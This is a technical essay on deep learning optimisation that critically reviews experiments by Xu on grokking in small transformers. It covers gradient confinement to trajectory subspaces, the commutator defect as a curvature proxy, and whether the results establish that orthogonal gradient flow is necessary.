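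The choice of measure also affects which settings an experimenter picks for the baseline. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* compares Muon with a slower AdamW setting because all five runs at the fastest AdamW setting ended near chance. No Muon setting was completely stable, so the paper uses the fastest one. Muon's lead is therefore partly due to comparing a setting chosen for speed with one chosen for stability. After grokking addition, the Muon run fell below 95% at 194 evaluations and the AdamW run at none. Wang found Muon steadier than AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, so the settings seem to matter at least as much for stability as the choice of optimiser.

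## Confining the gradient to the main directions of an earlier run

Most of the interventions described so far were meant to bring grokking forward, but Xu tried to prevent it. In three studies from February 2026, Xu trained a network, found the few directions in which its weights had mainly moved, and trained it again while shrinking the part of the gradient orthogonal to those directions. On modular arithmetic this delayed grokking, and no network grokked when Xu removed the orthogonal part completely. Xu concluded that grokking requires movement outside the main directions. The results on other tasks were less clear.

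### Finding the trajectory subspace

The arithmetic networks were two-layer transformers. Each layer has four 128 × 128 attention weight matrices (query, key, value and output), which control how the network combines information from its two inputs. Xu saved these matrices every 100 steps, subtracted their initial values, and flattened each difference into a row of 16,384 numbers. The rows for one matrix record its path through training.

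Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions that account for most of the variation among such rows. Suppose two weights move from (0, 0) to (2, 1), then to (4, 2) and (6, 3). All the variation lies along (2, 1), so the first principal component accounts for 100% of it. If the path also wobbled sideways, a second component at right angles to the first would account for the wobble. PCA subtracts the average row from each row and takes the singular value decomposition of the result. Each direction's share of the variation is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

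In the networks that grokked, the first component accounted for 68 to 83% of the variation, 5 to 20 standard deviations above its share in random walks. However, smooth paths tend to give high shares anyway, and training without weight decay also produced them.

Xu kept the two leading directions of each of the eight matrices, 16 in total, and extended each direction to the whole network by setting the entries for all other weights to zero. An orthonormal basis for these directions gives the matrix *B* used to split the gradient. The directions span the *trajectory subspace*, which Xu calls the execution manifold, a term from an earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026).

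The directions in this subspace don't involve the number embeddings, the output layer or the feed-forward layers, which process each input position separately. These parts contain more than half of the network's weights, and their entire gradient is orthogonal to the subspace.

### What the commutator defect measures

Xu's interest in the other directions came from a measurement called the commutator defect. Choose two batches of training examples, A and B. From the current weights, take a plain gradient step on A and then one on B. Then go back to the start and take the steps in the opposite order. If each batch's gradient were the same everywhere, both routes would end at the same point. On a curved loss surface, the first step changes the gradient used for the second, so the end points can differ. The defect is the distance between them, divided by the lengths of the two steps as measured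 from the start:

D = ‖w_AB − w_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

For example, suppose the weights start at (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the loss 2w₁² and batch B has the loss ½(w₁ + w₂)², so their gradients at the start are (4, 0) and (2, 2). Stepping on A first moves the weights to (0.6, 1) and then (0.44, 0.84). Stepping on B first moves them to (0.8, 0.8) and then (0.48, 0.8). The end points are 0.057 apart and the two first steps are 0.4 and 0.283 long, so the defect is 0.057 / (0.4 × 0.283) = 0.5.

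Xu used a fixed step size of 0.001 and took the median over nine pairs of batches. For small steps,

w_AB − w_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, of the two batches' losses. The η² cancels when one divides by the step lengths.

The formula shows why the defect is only a rough proxy for curvature. If A and B were the same batch, the defect would be zero however curved the loss was. If both gradients halve while the curvature stays the same, the distance between the end points halves but the product of the step lengths falls to a quarter, so the defect doubles. Gradients shrink after a network has fitted its training set, which may explain part of a late rise in the defect.

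### Why movement outside the subspace should matter

Xu split the vector between the two end points into a part inside the trajectory subspace and a part outside it. In all 36 conditions tested (six operations, with and without weight decay, three seeds each), nearly all of the vector's length lay outside. The earlier paper *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* had reported that more than 92% lay outside. Xu took this to mean that curvature does not push the weights out of the subspace they are moving in.

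As Xu recognised, the number of dimensions alone would produce much the same result, so a better test is to compare the trajectory subspace with random subspaces of the same size. It captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the vector as the random subspaces did. Because these ratios are above 1, the vector leans slightly towards the trajectory subspace, although Xu's abstract describes it as mostly orthogonal "even relative to random baselines".

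The defect also grew before grokking. Xu defined its onset as the first step where it exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs that grokked (four operations, three seeds each), the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, and the defect grew at least 513-fold. On two harder operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, it grew at most 47-fold and no network grokked.

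These differences are clear only in hindsight, because the early curves overlap. When Xu trained 12 networks on the four easier operations without weight decay, the defect also rose at a comparable rate, but only one network generalised. Xu therefore calls growing curvature necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

Xu proposes that while a network has only memorised its training set, its weights move within a subspace of a few directions. Curvature builds up in the other directions until the weights, pushed by weight decay, leave the subspace and reach a solution that generalises. If this is right, blocking movement outside the subspace should prevent grokking, and pushing the weights in the directions of high curvature might make it happen sooner.

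Xu also links the rising defect to the singular values of the query matrix. In one addition run, the two largest were almost equal at step 1,700, the defect rose sharply at step 2,000, one singular value pulled ahead at step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100. When two singular values are nearly equal, small changes to the matrix can rotate their directions a long way, so different batches may pull the matrix in different ways. The order was different in the sequence tasks of Xu's second study, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, where one singular value pulled clearly ahead only after the network had generalised.

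### Suppression and kicks on modular arithmetic

To test the explanation, Xu retrained the networks and changed the gradient at every step after step 500, by which time they had memorised the training set:

g → g∥ + (1 − s) g⊥

The reference is the trajectory subspace, which is spanned by the 16 chosen directions, and *s* is the confinement strength. At *s* = 0 the gradient is unchanged. At *s* = 0.75 a quarter of its component orthogonal to the subspace remains, and at *s* = 1 that component is removed entirely.

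Strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 delayed grokking by increasing amounts. At 0.75 the delay was 600 to 800 steps, which Xu reports as 20 to 25% for all four operations. That percentage is roughly right for addition, which normally groks at about step 2,900. It is too low for a² + b², which normally groks at about step 1,900, because even a 600-step delay there is 32%. At a strength of 1, none of the 12 runs grokked.

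As a control, Xu confined the gradient to random subspaces that also had 16 directions. At partial strengths, the grok step stayed within 50 steps of its normal value. At s = 1, confining the gradient to random subspaces also prevented grokking, and Xu accepts that any 16 directions out of 290,000 are too few. Only the partial-strength runs therefore support the claim that the trajectory subspace is special.

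In the abstract, Xu concludes that gradient flow orthogonal to the subspace is necessary for grokking. In the discussion of the experiment, Xu concludes instead that grokking needs movement along the learned directions, since using random subspaces at partial strength caused no delay. These claims differ because the intervention keeps the gradient along the learned directions and weakens everything else. Whether either claim follows depends on what else the intervention changes.

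Xu also tried the opposite, pushing the weights along the commutator vector to see whether grokking would come sooner. Starting at step 500, Xu added a kick in this direction every 50 steps and recalculated the direction each time. The kicks were 50, 100, 200 or 500 times as long as a gradient step. In other runs, Xu used kicks of the same size in random orthogonal directions.

None of the kicks accelerated grokking. All 27 runs used addition, and all generalised at around step 3,200. Testing four kick sizes in two kinds of direction with three seeds takes 24 runs, so the other three were probably baselines without kicks. Xu concluded that a large defect is a sign of the coming transition, but that an experimenter can't trigger the transition by raising the defect.

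### SCAN and Dyck sequences

Xu's second study used two tasks outside arithmetic. In SCAN, a network translates short commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Xu trained a transformer with about 1.5 million weights on 2,048 command-action pairs. In the Dyck task, a transformer with about 150,000 weights reads a string of 24 brackets and gives the nesting depth at each position. All runs used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001 for SCAN and 0.001 for Dyck.

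After a normal run to find the trajectory subspace, Xu retrained each network from the same starting weights with one of four changes. Two were meant to increase the defect. One gave a single large kick along the commutator direction, and the other repeatedly injected noise orthogonal to the current gradient (not to the trajectory subspace). The other two changes were meant to suppress movement outside the subspace. One projected the gradient as in the arithmetic study, and the other penalized the gradient's component orthogonal to the subspace. The table gives the approximate grok steps reported in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, with Xu's percentages where available.

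| Change | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| Single kick | did not grok | 1,500 (50% faster) |
| Repeated noise | 8,500 (32% faster) | 40% faster |
| Projection | 28,500 (2.3 times slower) | 4,500 (50% slower) |
| Penalty | did not grok | delayed by a similar amount |

Projection only delayed grokking on both tasks, whereas at full strength it prevented grokking on modular arithmetic. On SCAN, the penalty did more harm than projection, even though Xu introduced the penalty as the softer form of suppression. Increasing the strength of each kind of suppression lengthened the delay.

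The published SCAN figures, 32% faster with noise and 2.3 times slower with projection, do not match their stated baseline. Xu says both are relative to the fastest unmodified run, which grokked at about step 9,500. Against that run, noise made grokking only 11% faster and projection made it 3.0 times slower. The published figures fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, three unmodified SCAN runs at the same learning rate grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200. All three were faster than the run with noise, so the evidence that noise helps on SCAN is weak.

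The Dyck baseline has a similar problem. The 2,900-step figure comes from the fastest of three seeds, and the other two took 4,400 and 7,500 steps without any intervention. The projected run's 4,500 steps fall within that range. These grok steps are also counted to when accuracy held at 98%, rather than when it first reached that level. With the same three seeds, accuracy first passed 95% between steps 600 and 1,400, so the interventions may have changed how quickly accuracy settled more than when it first rose.

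Xu sees a spectrum in these results. Modular arithmetic is "rigid", because kicks do nothing and projection prevents grokking. Dyck responds to every intervention, and SCAN lies in between, since noise seemed to help but a large kick was destructive. Xu suggests the difference reflects how complicated the general solution is. Counting brackets needs only a simple mechanism, whereas SCAN needs the part of the network that reads the command to work with the part that writes the actions.

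Xu also concludes that orthogonal movement is necessary on all three kinds of task, but in doing so treats a delay as evidence of necessity. The summary table for the comparison lists results for noise and a penalty on modular arithmetic as coming from the first study, but that study describes only projection and kicks.

### Deleting small fractions in multi-task training

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained each transformer on two or three operations modulo 97 at once. The operations shared every layer except the output layers. The two-task networks learned addition and multiplication, and the three-task networks also learned x² + y². Sharing slowed grokking. At a weight decay of 1, the two-task networks took an average of 13,333 steps to grok addition, compared with about 2,900 for networks that learned only addition.

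Xu again removed part of the gradient orthogonal to the trajectory subspace, but started with much smaller fractions. A deletion of 1% corresponds to s = 0.01. Every run in the two tables below used seed 42 and a weight decay of 1, and the threshold for the grok step is again 90%. The two-task runs had a limit of 50,000 steps:

| Deleted | Mean delay | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
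| 0% | – | 14,100 | 14,000 |
| 1% | 29% | 18,100 | 18,100 |
| 2% | 50% | 21,200 | 20,900 |
| 3% | 67% | 23,500 | 23,300 |
| 5% | 163% | 37,000 | 36,800 |
| 7% | 203% | 42,600 | 42,400 |
| 10% | – | none | none |
| 15% | – | none | none |
| 25% | – | none | none |
| 50% | 163% | 36,900 | 36,800 |

The three-task runs had a limit of 60,000 steps:

| Deleted | Mean delay | Addition | Multiplication | x² + y² |
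|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 25,600 | 18,200 | 23,400 |
| 1% | 27% | 35,200 | 21,200 | 28,800 |
| 2% | 62% | 42,400 | 30,200 | 36,000 |
| 3% | 45% | 35,000 | 29,000 | 33,600 |
| 5% | 43% | 35,400 | 26,800 | 33,800 |
| 7% | 124% | 56,000 | 44,600 | 49,600 |
| 10% | – | none | none | none |
| 15% | – | none | none | none |
| 25% | – | none | none | none |

Networks trained on two operations were far more sensitive to removing the orthogonal component than those trained on one. Removing 75% of it delayed grokking by only 600 to 800 steps in a single-task network, whereas removing 1% delayed it by about 4,000 steps in the two-task network. The two-task network did not grok when 10, 15 or 25% was removed, but it did at 50%, with the same delay as at 5%.

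Xu's text and tables disagree in several places. The main text gives a delay of about 37% for the three tasks at 1% deletion, but that is the figure for addition alone, and the mean over the three operations is 27%. The main text also describes a delay that rises steadily up to 7% deletion, but in the table the delay drops between 2% and 5% deletion, as Xu notes in an appendix. According to the abstract, removing less than 10% of the orthogonal component eliminates grokking, but in both tables the networks still grokked at 7% and first failed at 10%.

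There is a larger conflict in the results for the two-task network at 25%. In a separate experiment with three seeds, Xu found that a confinement strength of 0.25 only delayed grokking, by 70 to 140%. With seed 42, grokking moved from about step 13,900 to step 23,700. Using a random subspace at the same strength had no effect. In the table, however, a 25% deletion prevented grokking for 50,000 steps with the same seed and weight decay. Both experiments use the same formula, so the results conflict unless some other setting differed.

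The smaller delays are hard to interpret because the deletion experiment used only one seed. In Xu's main three-task results, the network with seed 42 and no deletion grokked addition at step 30,500, whereas the deletion table gives 25,600. The other two seeds took 19,000 and 13,900 steps. A 27% delay is small compared with that variation, although the failures at 10% deletion and above are harder to dismiss. Xu lists the use of a single seed and a single weight decay value among the study's limitations.

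Xu compares the threshold near 10% to percolation, in which a material suddenly stops letting fluid through once enough of its channels are blocked. In this picture, narrow routes lead from the memorising solution to the generalising one, and deleting 10% of the orthogonal component closes them. Deleting 50% disrupts training so much that the two-task network finds a different route. Xu argues that the three-task network has no alternative route because the third operation uses up its spare capacity. But the two-task network recovered only at 50%, and the three-task results stop at 25%, so they do not show whether the three-task network would also have recovered at 50%.

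The argument about spare capacity comes from a separate reconstruction test. Xu started from a network's initial weights and added back only the part of its total movement that lay along the first *k* principal directions of its path. Two-task networks needed an average of 5.0 to 8.3 directions, depending on weight decay, before every operation passed 90% accuracy, while three-task networks needed 4.3 to 6.3. Xu infers that a third task forces the solution into a tighter space with less spare capacity.

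The same test led Xu to distinguish a "scaffold" from a "solution". In the seed-42 runs at a weight decay of 1, the first three directions accounted for 98% or more of the movement. Xu says they contribute nothing to generalisation and are the scaffold for memorising, while the solution lies in the small remainder. The reconstruction results support a weaker version of this claim. With only the first direction, the two-task network scored 3.5% on addition and 7.4% on multiplication. But with three directions, the three-task network reached 74% on addition, 89% on multiplication and 95% on x² + y².

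Xu also describes the deleted updates as less than 1% of the gradient's variance. But the figure of under 1% reported with the reconstruction test is for variation in the weights' path, not the gradient. Nearly all of the gradient can lie outside the subspace.

### A later test on the attention weights

In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (April 2026), Xu questioned whether the path of the weights is a good guide to what a network is learning. Xu nudged the attention weights in various directions and measured how much this changed the way the correct output depended on the inputs. For networks trained on one operation, the peak effect was 3 to 9 times that of random directions for the leading directions of recent AdamW updates, and about 100 to 330 times for the leading directions of recent gradients.

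In a network trained on four operations at once, the update directions did no better than random ones, while directions from gradients calculated separately for each operation had 20 to 45 times the effect. Xu attributes the gap to momentum, Adam's rescaling, weight decay and the mixing of tasks, all of which alter an update's direction. Xu acknowledges that some of the advantage is built in, because the gradient and the measured effect depend on the same derivatives of the network.

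Xu also ran a narrower version of the confinement experiment, restricting only the attention weights to a subspace of three directions. Grokking came about 2.3 times sooner on both addition and multiplication, with three seeds. Random directions and directions taken from recent training showed no clear difference. Xu concludes that the number of directions matters here, not which ones they are, and that most of the ordinary movement of the attention weights does not help grokking.

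Removing the three learned directions did not prevent grokking either. Removing them first appeared to speed up grokking by a factor of 1.21, but the effect disappeared when Xu projected the gradient instead of the finished AdamW update. In all these runs, the embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer trained freely, whereas in the earlier arithmetic runs at s = 1 they received no gradient.

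## Whether the confinement experiments establish necessity

The trajectory subspace consists of the few directions in which the weights mostly moved during an earlier run. Xu concluded that gradient flow orthogonal to this subspace is necessary for grokking. Whether the experiments show this depends on what "necessary" means and on what else changes when an experimenter shrinks the orthogonal part of the gradient.

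### Delay, failure and necessity

Suppose an experimenter blocks some part of training, X, and the network groks late or not at all. Four claims might seem to follow, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Blocking X delays grokking | Blocked runs grok later than matched unblocked runs, by more than seeds normally differ |
| Blocking X prevents grokking within a budget | Blocked runs end without grokking |
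| X is necessary under a fixed recipe | With this task, optimiser and budget, no run groks without X, whatever the seed and however one blocks X |
| X is necessary under every recipe | A proof, or failures across very different tasks, optimisers and budgets |

Weight decay illustrates the gap between the last two claims, since networks need it to grok under some recipes but not under others.

Many of Xu's results support only the first claim. At partial strength, the networks trained on a single arithmetic operation still grokked, but late. Xu generally trained for up to 200,000 steps but gives no separate limit for the runs that failed at full strength. The runs that failed in the multi-task study also had a fixed training limit.

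The SCAN and Dyck results may count against necessity. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes the projection on these tasks as removing the orthogonal component, yet the networks still grokked. If the projection removed the whole component, it was not necessary for grokking in these networks. If it removed only part, the runs show a delay but don't establish what would happen without the rest.

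Xu's reconstruction test shows that the strongest claim is false for at least one kind of trajectory subspace. When Xu rebuilt a two-task network using only seven principal directions of its path, it scored 96.1% on addition and 98.4% on multiplication. The weights could therefore move straight from their starting point to a solution that generalises, without moving orthogonally to those seven directions. This does not show that an optimiser could find that route by itself. The seven directions also cover all the network's weights, whereas the 16 directions in the single-task experiment cover only the attention matrices.

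### Woodward's conditions for an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), set out when changing one thing is a fair test of whether it causes another. Call the manipulation I, the suspected cause X and the outcome Y. In simplified form, Woodward's conditions are:

1. I changes X.
2. I takes control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. I affects Y only through X.
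4. I is statistically independent of other causes of Y that don't act through X.

Suppose a gardener moves a plant to a dark cellar to test whether it needs light to flower. The cellar is also colder, so if the plant fails to flower, the gardener cannot tell whether darkness or cold was responsible. The test violates the third condition. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several causes at once "fat-handed".

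In Xu's experiments, I is the confinement strength, X is orthogonal gradient flow and Y is the grok step. The fourth condition is the easiest to satisfy, because an experimenter can choose the strength freely and use the same seeds at every strength. The second holds for the gradient only at full strength, because at partial strength the orthogonal component is a fixed fraction of whatever the network produces and can grow again during training.

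The first and third conditions cause more trouble because AdamW comes between the gradient and the weights. It can undo the change the experimenter intended and introduce others.

Delaying grokking would not establish necessity, even if the intervention met all four conditions. For Woodward, X is a cause of Y if changing X through such an intervention changes Y. The delay would therefore show that orthogonal gradient flow influences when a network groks, but not that the network cannot grok without it.

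### The premises of Xu's argument

Xu does not set the argument out formally, but it seems to have these premises:

1. During training, the weights move mainly along a few directions.
2. Before the network generalises, curvature grows mainly in the other directions.
3. Shrinking the gradient's orthogonal component delays grokking, and removing it prevents grokking.
4. Doing the same with a random subspace of equal size causes no delay at partial strength.
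5. The intervention affects grokking only by reducing orthogonal gradient flow.

From these Xu concludes that orthogonal gradient flow is necessary for grokking. The last premise is unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The premise about a few main directions is reasonable for attention weights in single-task networks but weaker with more tasks. Xu reports that the first direction accounts for 55 to 77% of the variation with two tasks and 49 to 65% with three.

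Weight decay may produce part of this pattern. By itself, decay would move each weight matrix in a straight line from its initial value towards zero, and that line would appear as a principal direction. On SCAN and Dyck, the first direction accounted for 70 to 90% of the variation with weight decay and only 15 to 30% without it. But in three-task networks the share was higher without decay, so decay can't fully explain the pattern.

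The premise about curvature depends on the choice of subspace. In the original measurements, almost the whole commutator vector lay outside the trajectory subspace. A revised version of Xu's paper adds a measurement using what Xu calls a local subspace, which contained nearly all of the commutator vector in networks that grokked, apart from a dip during memorisation. Xu's second study also describes the rise in the defect on Dyck as structured curvature "within the learning subspace". It is therefore unclear whether the curvature associated with grokking lies outside the directions in which the network is learning.

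### One experiment with two descriptions

Xu draws conclusions about opposite parts of the gradient from the confinement experiment. The abstract states that grokking needs orthogonal gradient flow, while the discussion states that it needs movement along the learned directions.

The revised version did not resolve this. It adds an analysis of singular values but leaves the captions for the confinement experiment unchanged. One caption still presents the experiment as evidence that the trajectory subspace is special, while the abstract still emphasises the orthogonal component. Xu's two later studies cite the result as showing that orthogonal gradient flow is necessary.

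The operation can test only the abstract's claim, because it never weakens the parallel component. To test whether movement along the learned directions is necessary for grokking, one would have to remove g∥ and keep g⊥.

Xu supports the other claim with a comparison to random subspaces, but that comparison is evidence against it. With a random subspace at s = 0.75, nearly the whole gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size, including its component along the learned directions, and grokking comes at about the normal time. With the trajectory subspace, the component along the learned directions keeps its full strength while the rest shrinks to a quarter, and grokking comes 600 to 800 steps later. So the networks that kept more of the gradient along the learned directions grokked later, which fits the claim that orthogonal flow matters but fits equally well with the idea that too much movement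 along the learned directions slows grokking.

In the conclusion, Xu goes further and infers that growth of curvature outside the subspace is necessary. That inference would require evidence that the confined networks developed less curvature. For the arithmetic runs, Xu reports when and how often the confined networks grokked, but not their commutator defect.

### What partial confinement changes under Adam

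Adam largely cancels a constant factor applied to the whole gradient, so multiplying the orthogonal component by 1 − s has a similar effect to multiplying the parallel component by 1/(1 − s). That second factor is 1.33 at s = 0.25, 2 at s = 0.5 and 4 at s = 0.75.

The cancellation is most complete outside the attention matrices. The trajectory subspace contains no directions there, so the intervention multiplies the gradient of each of those weights by the same factor, 1 − s, at every step. Adam removes that factor once its averages have adjusted. If the gradient were steady and the intervention cut it to a quarter from step 500 onward, Xu's Adam settings would bring the step size back to 98% of normal within 300 steps. The weights would lose about 80 steps' worth of movement in total. These weights, which make up more than half of the network, would then keep learning at close to their usual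 speed despite the 75% cut to their gradient.

The length of the delay supports this calculation. Addition normally groks at about step 2,900, which is 2,400 steps after the intervention begins. If orthogonal movement had fallen to a quarter of its usual amount and grokking depended on the total, those 2,400 steps would have become 9,600, a delay of 7,200. The actual delay was 600 to 800 steps. Either Adam restored most of the orthogonal movement, or grokking depends on it much less than proportionally.

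The random control is even closer to an ordinary run. A random subspace of 16 directions contains on average 16/290,000, or about 0.006%, of a gradient's squared length, which corresponds to about 0.7% of its length. At s = 0.75, the control shortens the gradient to about a quarter of its length and turns it by only 1.3 degrees. Adam cancels most of the change in length, so there should be almost no delay, and Xu found a delay of less than 50 steps.

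This result also suggests that Xu projected the gradient before passing it to Adam, as the formula implies. If Xu had projected the finished Adam step instead, the random control would have cut the learning part of every step to a quarter while leaving weight decay unchanged. That would probably have changed the grok step substantially, but the grok step hardly changed.

Using the same number of directions and the same strength does not make the two interventions equally large. How far the gradient turns depends on how much of it lies inside the subspace:

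| Share of gradient length inside | Turn at s = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (random subspace) | 1.3° |
| 2% | 3.4° |
| 10% | 16° |
| 30% | 34° |

Xu does not report this share for the trajectory subspace. It is probably larger than for a random subspace, because these are the directions in which the weights had moved. If the share was 10%, the main intervention turned the gradient about 12 times as far as the control did. The control would then show that a very small change is harmless, but not that a change as large as the main intervention's would be harmless in other directions.

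Xu's idea that the main directions are a scaffold for memorising could also explain the delay. If they play that role in single-task networks too, amplifying the gradient along them fourfold could delay grokking because the extra movement along them prolongs memorisation, even if the network has enough orthogonal movement to grok.

Gradient clipping could strengthen this side effect if it happens after the projection. Xu caps the gradient's length at 1 but does not state the order. Suppose a gradient has length 4, with a component of 0.4 inside the subspace and 3.98 outside it. In an unmodified run, clipping reduces these to 0.1 and 0.995. If the projection at s = 0.75 comes first, it leaves 0.4 and 0.995, and clipping then reduces them to 0.37 and 0.93. Adam then receives almost the same component outside the subspace as in the unmodified run, but nearly four times the component inside it.

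If clipping comes first, Adam receives 0.1 and 0.25 instead. The ratio between the components rises fourfold in either order, but only clipping first makes the orthogonal component much smaller. The order may matter little in practice, since gradients are often too small to need clipping once a network has fitted its training set.

### What stops at full strength

At s = 0.99, Adam would still restore most of the movement in weights outside the attention matrices, as long as their gradients stayed well above the constant ε. At s = 1, those weights have zero gradient, which Adam can't scale back up, so they stop learning. The failures at full strength therefore don't simply continue the gradual trend at partial strength, because the intervention now affects a different part of the network.

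The frozen weights include the number embeddings, which Wang found to be concentrated on a few frequencies in AdamW networks that had grokked addition. A network whose embeddings were frozen at step 500 would have to generalise with the embeddings it had when it memorised the training set.

Weight decay continues to shrink the frozen weights. With PyTorch's AdamW, a weight frozen at step 500 has shrunk to about 9% of its size by step 2,900, when the network normally groks addition, and to about 1% by step 5,000. The network's normalisation layers compensate for some of this shrinkage but cannot restore the learning that the intervention blocked.

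Xu doesn't report training accuracy for these runs, so we can't tell whether they kept their fit to the training set. If accuracy fell, the intervention stopped learning in general, and the failure to generalise reveals little about grokking in particular.

Even at full strength, the intervention does not keep the weights inside the subspace, because Adam changes the direction of the step. If the entries of the projected gradient follow a bell curve and Adam turns them all into steps of equal size, the resulting step is about 37 degrees away from the projected gradient, and 36% of its squared length is at right angles to it. Weight decay also moves the weights out of the subspace. On Xu's account, grokking happens when the weights escape from the subspace, but in these runs the weights could leave it without the model grokking. The intervention removes the loss gradient in the orthogonal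 directions but does not prevent movement in them.

Random subspaces also prevented grokking at s = 1, as one would expect if the failure comes from having too few weights that can learn. In Xu's later experiment, networks grokked sooner than usual when only their attention weights were confined, which also supports this explanation. That experiment shows that a network can grok when its attention weights have very few directions available, but it doesn't prove that the frozen layers caused the earlier failures, because the set-ups differ in other ways.

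The 12 failures therefore show that blocking the gradient in this way prevents grokking within the budget. This does not establish that orthogonal gradient flow is necessary under the fixed recipe, because blocking it only in the attention matrices might give a different result.

### Deletion curves from a single seed

The multi-task study seems to offer stronger evidence, because deleting just 10% of the orthogonal component prevented grokking, even though all the weights can still learn at that strength. But each deletion curve comes from one seed, and the runs had a fixed limit.

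For the two-task network, the trend is unlikely to be chance. The grok step rose with each increase in deletion strength from 0% to 7%. If deletion had no effect, six runs would fall in that order only once in 720 times. The three-task curve is less regular. Over the same range, the rank correlation between deletion strength and mean grok step is 0.77, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

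The size of the small delays is much less certain. The two-task run with 1% deleted grokked at step 18,100, only slightly later than the slowest of three unmodified networks, which grokked between steps 9,700 and 16,100. Runs with the same seed also vary. Xu ran the unmodified three-task network twice with seed 42, and deleting 1% delayed grokking on addition by 38% relative to the faster run but 15% relative to the slower one.

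The 29% delay after deleting 1% of one component is also puzzling, because that deletion rotates the gradient by at most 0.29 degrees, no matter how the gradient is divided between the two components. In single-task networks, the random control at s = 0.75 rotated the gradient by more than that without any clear effect. Small rotations in a consistent direction may add up over thousands of steps, and multi-task networks may be more sensitive. Still, this result needs more seeds before it can support a theory of narrow routes closing.

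The sharp threshold at 10% may come from the step limit. Xu notes that at low strengths, each percentage point deleted adds about 4,000 steps to the two-task delay, and the average increase per point up to 7% is about the same. At that rate, the network with 10% deleted would grok at about step 54,000, but the run ended at step 50,000. With 15% deleted, it would grok at about step 74,000. The three-task network has the same problem, since it grokked addition at step 56,000 with 7% deleted and its limit was 60,000.

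Xu also counts a run as failed if any one operation doesn't reach 90% accuracy, so the three-task failures don't establish that every operation failed. At 7% deletion, multiplication grokked more than 11,000 steps before addition, so it may also have succeeded at 10%.

The recovery at 50% deletion is hard to explain by the step limit, because the same trend would predict grokking far beyond step 50,000 in that run. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the orthogonal gradient is necessary. The network with 50% deleted kept a smaller share of its orthogonal gradient than the networks with 10 to 25% deleted, yet it grokked and they did not, so their failure cannot have been due simply to having too little of that component.

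Xu may be right that heavy deletion forces the network onto a different route, but this explanation weakens the original claim. If another route exists with the same task and optimiser, the full orthogonal component is necessary at most for the usual route. A simpler possibility is that results near these deletion strengths vary a lot from run to run. Xu's separate experiment with three seeds, where deleting 25% delayed grokking but did not prevent it, supports this.

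### The best case for Xu

A defender of Xu could set aside the full-strength failures and rely on the contrast at partial strength, where only confinement to the trajectory subspace clearly delayed grokking. A faulty projection or a general weakening of the gradient should have affected both conditions. Even the largest kicks did not noticeably change when networks grokked addition, so disturbance in general does not easily delay grokking.

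The three-seed result on two tasks is probably the strongest evidence. A strength of 0.25 amplifies the parallel component by only a third, yet grokking took about twice as long in Xu's runs, with no such delay for a random subspace. The delay recurred on SCAN, where the projected network took longer than every unmodified one. The evidence on Dyck is weaker because the projected run was within the normal range of seeds.

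The penalty experiments add some support because they suppress orthogonal gradient flow in another way. If the penalty is on the squared length of the orthogonal component, it steers the weights towards regions where the loss is flat in those directions. This has different side effects from rescaling a gradient under Adam, so agreement would be useful evidence. The two methods roughly agreed on Dyck but not on SCAN, which suggests that the method of suppression matters as well as the amount.

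Together these results make a good case that the trajectory subspace matters for the timing of grokking. They support the claim that networks grok later when their gradients favour the main directions of an earlier run. Because that claim concerns the balance between the orthogonal and parallel components, it doesn't require separating "less orthogonal" from "more parallel", which describe nearly the same change under Adam. But showing that orthogonal flow is necessary would require testing what happens without it, and changing the balance does not remove it.

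The delay recurred across tasks, which makes it less likely to be peculiar to modular arithmetic. But all three studies used AdamW with gradient clipping, and the confinement experiments used a weight decay of 1. Each new task therefore repeated the side effects along with the intervention, so the recurrence does not remove this difficulty.

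## Tests that separate a cause from its side effects

Xu's main confinement experiment weakened only the part of the gradient outside the chosen subspace. A better test removes the outside part in one run and the inside part in another. Both runs project the gradient at every step, so if learning stops in only one, projection in general is not the cause. Researchers have run this comparison in ordinary training rather than grokking, using a subspace defined by curvature.

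### Removing each part of the gradient in turn

The dominant subspace is defined using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss in the direction of its eigenvector. In a network that classifies inputs into *k* classes, about *k* eigenvalues are usually far larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the directions orthogonal to it form the bulk subspace.

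*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the dominant subspace, and suggests that learning may happen there. Song, Ahn and Yun tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024) by training networks normally and then keeping only the dominant part or only the bulk part of each update. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the dominant part, but fell much as in ordinary training when they kept only the bulk part. They saw similar behaviour with momentum and adaptive optimisers.

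A two-weight example shows how most of the gradient can do nothing to reduce the loss. Suppose the loss is 50x² + ½y², starting from x = 0.1 and y = 1. The gradient is (10, 1), so the sharp direction x accounts for 99.5% of its length. At a learning rate of 0.02, SGD moves x back and forth between 0.1 and −0.1, while y shrinks by 2% per step. After 100 steps the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.51. Updating only y gives the same loss, whereas updating only x leaves it at 1. In real networks, noise from random batches can similarly keep the weights bouncing back and forth along the sharp directions.

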